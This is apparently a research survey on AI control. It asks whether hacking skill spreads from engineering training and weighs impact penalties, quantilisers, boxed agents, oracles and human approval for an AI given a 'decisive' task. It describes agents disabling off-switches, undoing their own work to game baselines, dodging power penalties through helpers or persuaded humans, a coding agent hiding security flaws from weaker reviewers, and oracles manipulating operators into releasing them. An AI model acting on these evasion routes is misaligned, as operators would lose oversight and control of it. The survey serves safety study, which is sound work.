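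Robotics is a harder test of generality for a model that learned mostly from text and images. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) explain that it requires a precise grasp of three-dimensional space as well as logic. They gave several language models control of various robot bodies, including a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The controls ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. Success with direct commands would be better evidence that abilities spread, because the model would have to work out for itself how to move the body.

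None of these examples shows what would happen if developers tried to keep abilities apart. Experiments on smaller models are more informative, because researchers can control what the models practise. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters extra training on logic puzzles alone, with no mathematics. The share of hard mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16 to 36 per cent. The model had presumably seen mathematics earlier, so the puzzles may have helped it use mathematics it had already learned.

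Training on mathematics itself has had less consistent effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on the same mathematical data. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to write proofs with textbooks it could consult. It gained 4.5 percentage points on reasoning about specialised knowledge and 1.2 on applying systems of rules, but its ability to follow set procedures seemed to benefit less.

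The training method can matter as much as the subject taught. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares two ways of training a small model to use software tools. The model averaged 43.57 per cent on science and mathematics questions after ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.88 per cent after learning from its own corrected answers.

Practice in one field can therefore improve a model's performance in another, leave it unchanged or almost destroy it. These effects are much less regular than the example of red and blue cars suggests, so developers have some reason to hope they could find a way to keep abilities apart. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about systems that become sufficiently superhuman at something, and these models are nowhere near that level.

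### An experiment that could settle the question

The most informative test would compare two AIs that were identical except for their training data. Both would practise engineering until they could solve problems that defeat the best human teams. One would otherwise train on the usual data, while the other would train on data with no hacking and as little strategy and persuasion as possible. Researchers would measure how far the AI trained on filtered data lagged behind the other in each of those skills, and repeat the comparison with larger and larger systems.

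Suppose that at one size, the unfiltered AI scored 50 on hacking and the filtered AI scored 10. If the scores were 95 and 10 once both AIs reached superhuman engineering ability, Ngo would be right about hacking, and operators might be able to use a decisive machine without much risk that it would take power itself. If they were 95 and 90, Yudkowsky would be right, because the filtered AI would have acquired most of the hacking ability through engineering. The results might also differ by skill, with hacking improving alongside engineering while persuasion stayed low.

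Both AIs would have to take the tests with the tools an engineer needs, such as a library and a computer for running programs. Researchers would also have to record how quickly the filtered AI caught up, since an AI that can become an expert hacker after a week of practice effectively has the ability already. If Yudkowsky is right, the final stage would be as dangerous as running any other superintelligence, so researchers would have to look for signs of convergence well before that stage.

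Researchers could start testing this on much weaker systems. They could remove security material from a coding model's training data and check whether the model still got better at attacking software as it became a better programmer. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, it is still an open question whether models can learn dangerous abilities from harmless data, how much data that would take, and how the answer changes with scale.

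## How much power each safety limit leaves

If an AI picks up hacking and strategy while it learns engineering, its operators will have to limit what it does with those skills. Researchers have proposed several limits, and most look convincing when the task is only to make one strawberry. It is less clear whether they would still work for a task large enough to give the operators decisive power.

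### Charging for side effects

An impact penalty makes an AI pay for changing the world:

score = value of the task − *λ* × impact

The number *λ* (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of impact. Every act moves atoms, and the differences spread for ever, so "impact" has to mean something narrower than any change at all. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) suggests describing the world by billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai. The AI would estimate how likely each combination of values was if its start signal got through, and how likely if a fault blocked the signal and it never ran. Its impact would be the largest gap between the two estimates for any one combination. Growing one strawberry should hardly move these figures, while taking over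 the planet should move a great many of them.

A decisive task should move many of them too. Suppose success at any task is worth 1 point, doing nothing scores 0, and disabling every rival's AI chips has an impact of 1,000 units. The AI will do it only if

1 − *λ* × 1,000 > 0, so *λ* < 0.001

The operators therefore set *λ* at 0.0005, and the decisive act scores 0.5. With the same setting, a strawberry plan that has an impact of 900, nearly as much as the decisive act, costs only 0.45 points. The AI would still prefer a gentle plan that worked equally well, since that would score 0.9995. But copying a strawberry cell by cell is hard, and the gentle plan may well fail:

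| Plan for the strawberry | Chance of success | Impact | Score at *λ* = 0.0005 | Score at *λ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 50% | 1 | 0.4995 | 0.49 |
| Drastic | 100% | 900 | 0.55 | −8 |

When the penalty is low enough to permit the decisive act, the AI chooses the drastic plan. The higher penalty leads it to choose the gentle plan but also rules out the decisive act.

The operators could keep *λ* high for the strawberry task and lower it for the decisive one. The AI would then do its most dangerous job under its weakest restraint, and its good record with strawberries would come from a higher *λ*. Making the decisive task worth more points doesn't help, because only the ratio of points to penalty matters.

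Finding the right penalty on impact, *λ*, is risky. The natural method is to start with a very high *λ*, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the operators might lower it a million times without incident, then skip the useful range and enter the dangerous one on the next step. In many cases there may be no useful range, because news that the AI had done anything at all might alter economic policy or the future of AI research, and a clever enough AI would foresee this and count it as impact.

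### Charging for changes in the AI's own power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put the charge somewhere else. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the AI a list of side goals and makes it pay for any change in how well it could pursue them:

penalty = sum over side goals of |best score after acting − best score after doing nothing|

The AI's reward then falls by *λ* times this penalty, divided by the total it could have attained by doing nothing. The AI would lose reward for seizing a factory, which would make it better at many side goals, and also for wrecking one, which would make it worse at them.

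The researchers tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. Five randomly chosen side goals were enough to make the agent careful. The full version also did not disable its off-switch. Doing nothing would have led to shutdown, and an agent that is off can't pursue any side goal, so disabling the switch counted as a large gain in ability. A simpler version that did not look several steps ahead failed to count most of that gain and disabled the switch.

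The penalty could also stop the agent from completing its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent lost its ability to pursue every side goal. The penalty for that loss made its reward for success 1 − *λ*. Whenever *λ* was above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

This penalty might leave the operators more power than a penalty on all changes to the world, because it counts only what the AI can do. A finished brain scanner that belongs to the operators may add little to the AI's abilities and a great deal to theirs. Unfortunately, the AI can also exploit the fact that only its own abilities count. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument by Armstrong that an AI can avoid a penalty on gaining power by building a helper that it does not control, since the helper's power does not count as the AI's. The AI could also persuade a human to do the work.

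### Compared with what?

Every impact penalty needs a baseline for what the world would be like without the AI's action, and Naiff and Goel describe a problem with each obvious choice. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI was switched on, the AI has a reason to stop everybody else from changing anything. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, it has a reason to undo its own work. In a test that Turner and colleagues ran, agents of this second kind rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this, but it fails for a self-driving car entering a bend, because doing nothing there means a crash.

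An AI that undid its effects to keep its impact low would do much more harm in a large task. Arbital's page *low impact* describes a hypothetical AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to restore the old death rate. If the operators ordered the AI to save the world from a hostile superintelligence, success would itself be a vast impact, so the AI would have a reason to choose the plan least likely to work.

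An AI also needs to know which changes matter. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that notices its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Compared with moving that much mass, killing every human is a small change. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that she doubted any measure could be useful without drawing on human values. For example, whether it matters that a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool depends on what people wanted the water for.

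If she is right, impact penalties lose some of their appeal, because their designers hoped to avoid describing what people care about. But that description may still be much simpler than a full account of human values. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a large event, though not on whether it was good.

### Penalties on language-model agents

*TASRA* (2023), a survey of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, found that nobody had applied impact controls to systems that work in natural language. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) later did so by adapting Turner's penalty to a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each of 300 real software faults, the agent wrote a minimal repair, a moderate one and a thorough one. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security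 flaw in the thorough repair. Ten reviewers, all running a weaker model, scored each repair, and a repair received a penalty for every point by which its scores differed from those of the minimal one. The size of the penalty per point, *λ*, rose whenever a flawed repair got through and fell whenever a sound one did, which steered the rate of flawed repairs towards a chosen target.

| Setting | Flawed repairs accepted | Faults fixed |
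|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal repair | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method closely matched its targets, and weak reviewers restrained a stronger agent. But at the 5 per cent target, the system kept only about 14 per cent of the advantage that thorough repairs had over minimal ones. In a text adventure game, however, a 15 per cent target cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward.

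Overman and Bayati say their method suits very rare catastrophes less well, because it controls an average over many actions and learns from its failures. This is a serious drawback for a decisive task, because operators who melt the wrong equipment, or release a machine that doesn't stop, may not get a second attempt with a higher *λ*.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a penalty that reduced helpfulness less. In its tests, agents could do each other favours, some of which would damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm in those risky cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, while the share of favours granted fell only from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. An automatic check that showed agents which later errors their changes had caused seemed to help them keep cooperating, and in safer ways. Still, almost a quarter of the risky favours did damage despite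 the penalty, which would be far too many if each one could be a catastrophe.

### Choosing from the best one per cent

A quantiliser limits how hard an AI searches instead of penalising it for results. Jessica Taylor proposed the design while at MIRI, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designers start with a trusted set of actions, for instance everything a human might do in the AI's place, weighted by how likely a human is to do it. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random.

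Throwing away the rest makes each surviving action 1/*q* times as likely as before, and nothing can gain more than that:

probability under the quantiliser ≤ probability under the trusted set ÷ *q*

The same factor limits expected harm. With *q* = 0.01, the AI does at most 100 times as much damage, on average, as actions drawn straight from the trusted set. A satisficer might hand its work to a maximiser, but this AI is unlikely to do so as long as people in its position rarely would.

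The bound works against the operators when they want something extraordinary. Suppose decisive plans have a probability of one in a billion in the trusted set, and disastrous actions one in a trillion:

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Chance of a decisive plan, at most | Chance of a disaster, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
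| One billionth | No limit | 1 in 1,000 |

At *q* = 0.01, the AI will almost never give its operators decisive power. To make a decisive plan likely, they must cut *q* to about a billionth, which raises the bound on harm to a billion times the trusted level. The guarantee is then useful only if disasters are extraordinarily rare among trusted actions. The strawberry duplication task has the same problem. A quantiliser could put a strawberry on a plate, because people do that all the time, but no human action in the trusted set copies a strawberry cell by cell.

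Splitting the job into steps doesn't solve the problem. If the AI makes ten choices in a row, each with a mild-looking *q* of 1/8, the factors of 8 multiply to 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The series can therefore reach a plan that was one in a billion, but the bound on harm grows by the same factor. This is one way to see why Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly when they act repeatedly. The operators could instead apply *q* once to the whole series, but they would then face the same problem as with a single choice.

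A better trusted set would help. If expert engineers drew up thousands of designs for a brain scanner and one in a thousand would work, a *q* of 0.001 could find a working one while multiplying harm by at most 1,000. The operators would sooner and more reliably get the best of what people can nearly do already. That could be valuable, but Yudkowsky expects a decisive act to require things that people could not have worked out. *Conservative planning*, which Yudkowsky also lists among the open problems, has the same weakness. An AI that keeps to plans like those its operators have approved before will, for example, cook a burrito rather than assemble one with nanotechnology, but operators have no approved examples of a decisive act to give it.

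Nobody seems to run true quantilisers on a large scale. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one contributor called how to train one an open problem. A close relative is common, however. In *best-of-n* sampling, which *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes as popular, a language model writes *n* answers, a scoring model rates them, and the system keeps the highest rated. If *u* is an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the weight that this method puts on it as

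*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹

which is never more than *n*. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore makes no answer more than 100 times as likely, just like a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01. The resemblance is only mathematical, though, because the starting answers come from the model itself and not from a set that anyone has reason to trust. *From Curiosity to Caution* also warns that the method can fail when the scoring model judges quality poorly, since the top-rated answer may be the one that best exploits its mistakes.

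### Limits on time and contact

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that should have no incentive to influence the outside world. It works in a sealed room with one human operator, who rewards it during a fixed episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything the agent caused outside would come too late to earn it a reward. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent eventually stops seeking power beyond the room. Until it has learned how its situation works, however, it might wrongly predict that outside events could still increase its reward.

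The operator can leave the room with whatever the agent has written, so this limit could still give people a great deal of power. But the agent is rewarded before the door opens, and so before anyone has built what it designed. A design for a missile defence needs only to impress the one person in the room, and its first real test may come a year later. Operators can therefore safely rely on such an agent only for work that somebody can judge before the door opens.

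Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used a stranger device to remove an oracle's interest in its readers. Their *counterfactual oracle* makes a prediction, and with a small probability an automatic system hides it from everyone, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer:

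reward = *E* × accuracy

*E* is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if people read it. The oracle earns points only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain anything by manipulating people and answers as though nobody will read it.

The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if its answers were not published. In a test with 26 fictional companies, publishing a forecast changed the profits. For example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 once the oracle had predicted 6. A simple neural network trained in this way predicted profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were unpublished, but it remained wrong when they were published.

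Profit forecasts would make the operators rich but would not give them decisive power. They might gain much more power by asking for the research report that their own laboratory would write over the next year without the oracle's help. If the oracle hid 1 per cent of its answers, they would usually receive a year's work at once. They could then start from that report and ask for the next year's, and they would have a 90 per cent chance of repeating this for ten years' work without a hidden answer. Ten years would be a far longer lead than AI companies have today.

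For the idea to work, somebody would have to score a long report automatically against the real one. Whenever the system hid an answer, the laboratory would also have to do the year's research without asking another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking one because it would spoil the prediction. Worse, if another group's dangerous AI would take over the laboratory during that year, an accurate prediction of the report would be a message from that AI.

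A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as the names of a thousand companies. The operators might ask it which of many research projects to fund, fund both its choice and one picked at random, and reward it according to how much better its choice did. The oracle could improve their decisions considerably, but it can't give them an invention that isn't on the list.

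Longer answers restore the risk that oracles will manipulate their operators. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to five bits but want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes ten bits. Two oracles could supply five bits each, but even if each half were harmless alone, together they might form a message that persuaded someone to release both oracles. The operators can avoid this only if they can check one half before asking for the other. They could do so with the digits of an RSA key because the theorem-proving oracle gave a proof with every answer, but half the design of an unfamiliar machine is much harder to check.

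### Waiting for a human to say yes

The best-understood limit is approval, where a person chooses each task and agrees to the plan. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued on Arbital that waiting for instructions would put a task AI at a great disadvantage. He pointed out that people would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision, and would need advice from other AI systems to decide well. Those systems would also have to wait for people. If every decision needed advice from three systems, and each of those needed advice from three more, a single order would lead to a total of 363 requests by the fifth level.

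As an alternative, Christiano proposed an AI that usually predicts what its operators would say and consults them only occasionally. He argued that if a system is safe when it always asks, a version that predicts the answers can fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, and thought an AI would not need a subtle understanding of human values to know that he would never give an order that led to his own death.

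Yudkowsky mostly accepted the logic but doubted that anyone should build an AI that could predict people so well. He imagined ten barrels that the AI can't see into. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that a person looking into the tenth will say "red", but the balls in it are white. In the same way, earlier answers may not settle some human judgments. He also worried about an important objection that a person would raise in only one round out of a hundred. An AI that always predicts the most likely response will never predict it, but a real person would have a 63 per cent chance of raising it at least once in a hundred independent rounds.

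Sampling predictions in proportion to their probability would help with the rare objection, but not with the barrels. Yudkowsky preferred an AI that avoided needless effects and told its operators about the large ones it expected. Christiano saw little hope in telling an AI to "do no harm" unless it could predict what people would call harm. Krakovna's doubt about impact measures is similar.

Christiano's point about competition is strongest for an AI that must compete every day with faster ones. It matters less to operators who need to finish one decisive project before their rivals catch up. With a six-month lead, they could answer several hundred questions about a brain scanner. The greater weakness of requiring approval is again that people may not understand the plan. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI searching for plans people would approve might find one that they would approve by mistake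 and that would kill them.

Developers of current agents rely on simple versions of this limit. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small agents repeat failed actions, concludes that step caps and confirmation of actions with side effects remain necessary. It adds that fixing the repetition could make agents more persistent, and a persistent agent may do more damage than one that gets stuck. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two guards that operate outside the model. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

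Such rules rarely get in the way of ordinary office work, where most jobs need few permissions and have few irreversible effects. But a decisive task such as melting the world's GPUs is about as irreversible as an action can be, so a guard like POLAR would have to block it or make an exception. A cap on steps would restrict a large project but not a powerful single action, such as publishing a self-copying program.

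### Keeping the limit for everything else

Most of these limits would leave much more power if the operators could lift them for one approved effect and keep them for all others. With an impact penalty, the formula would become

score = value of the task − *λ* × (total impact − approved impact)

If the operators approve the 1,000 units of impact that disabling the chips requires, they can leave *λ* at 0.01, and the AI could then do the decisive task under the same strict penalty as the strawberry task. A plan with 10 units of other impact would score 0.9, and one with 900 would score −8.

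It is hard to define which consequences belong to the approved effect. In an example on the *low impact* page, someone asks an AI to paint all cars pink. The owners will notice, and the AI should not prevent that. But if the paint contains nanomachines that keep copying themselves, the AI should not count the results as approved, even though they also follow from painting the cars. Exempting everything that follows from success would also exempt the nanomachines, and separating good consequences from bad ones requires the knowledge of human values that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

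The page suggests that a short list of exemptions might be enough for some tasks. For a cancer cure, the list might include people feeling healthier and more people being alive and using resources. For an act that stops every rival from building AI, the list would have to cover changed plans in every affected government and company, and probably much of the history that followed.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several ways to allow a single effect. The simplest leaves the AI's message out of the impact calculation, so the AI is penalized for all its effects except those that come through what it writes. This closes the other routes to power, but the message can be as dangerous as before.

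They also suggested judging the AI by an event that could have happened without it. Suppose it recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random picker chooses if the AI is off. A year later, the operators announce whether their stock beat the others. The AI must make the world where it ran and the operators announced success resemble one where the random picker got lucky. It may raise the chance of success from one in a thousand to near certainty, but it may not add side effects. This method works best when success was reasonably likely without the AI. If a machine that would give someone decisive power had only a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing without the AI, the comparison world would be so strange that the method might forbid very little.

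Their boldest idea divides a large effect between two AIs. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical, and each judges its own impact as if the other were switched off. On that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI treats its answer as having almost no impact. Together the two answers deflect the asteroid, and neither AI has a reason to include anything harmful. The method fails if the AIs can move about and discover each other, because each would then have to act as if the other were not there. It would suit a calculation much better than a month of laboratory work.

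Taylor expresses a similar hope for quantilisers. MIRI describes a "targeted-impact" version that has low impact in a chosen area but not necessarily elsewhere. For a decisive task, the designers would have to choose an area that included every way the AI might take power but excluded the effect they wanted.

An exemption is therefore most plausible when the approved effect stays in one place. For a brain scanner, the operators could approve one device and the files it produces, and penalize the AI for everything else that happens inside or outside the building. They couldn't draw such a boundary around destroying GPUs in every country. But the scanner becomes decisive only later, when people decide how to use it, and a far-sighted AI would count the results of their decisions as its own impact. The operators would have to exempt those results too. An AI that isn't penalized for what people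 do with its work also isn't penalized for influencing them, which brings back the loophole that Naiff and Goel describe.

The *low impact* page offers a more modest arrangement in which the measure only lists a plan's large effects in order of size, and the operators decide which to accept. They could approve the decisive effect, reject the rest, and require an *abortable* plan, meaning one they can stop halfway with little lasting change. For example, each nanomachine would carry a self-destruct switch. The arrangement would leave the operators nearly all the AI's power and would not restrain them. Its safety would depend on whether the list was complete and whether the operators understood it.

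The 2026 experiments slightly support relaxing a limit selectively. Overman and Bayati's penalty applied to any difference from the minimal repair, good or bad, and at its stricter settings it removed most of the benefit of thorough work. The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* applied only to harm that the researchers had already identified, and it preserved most of the cooperation. The two tests differ in too many other ways for a firm comparison, and neither involved an effect where a single mistake would be dangerous.
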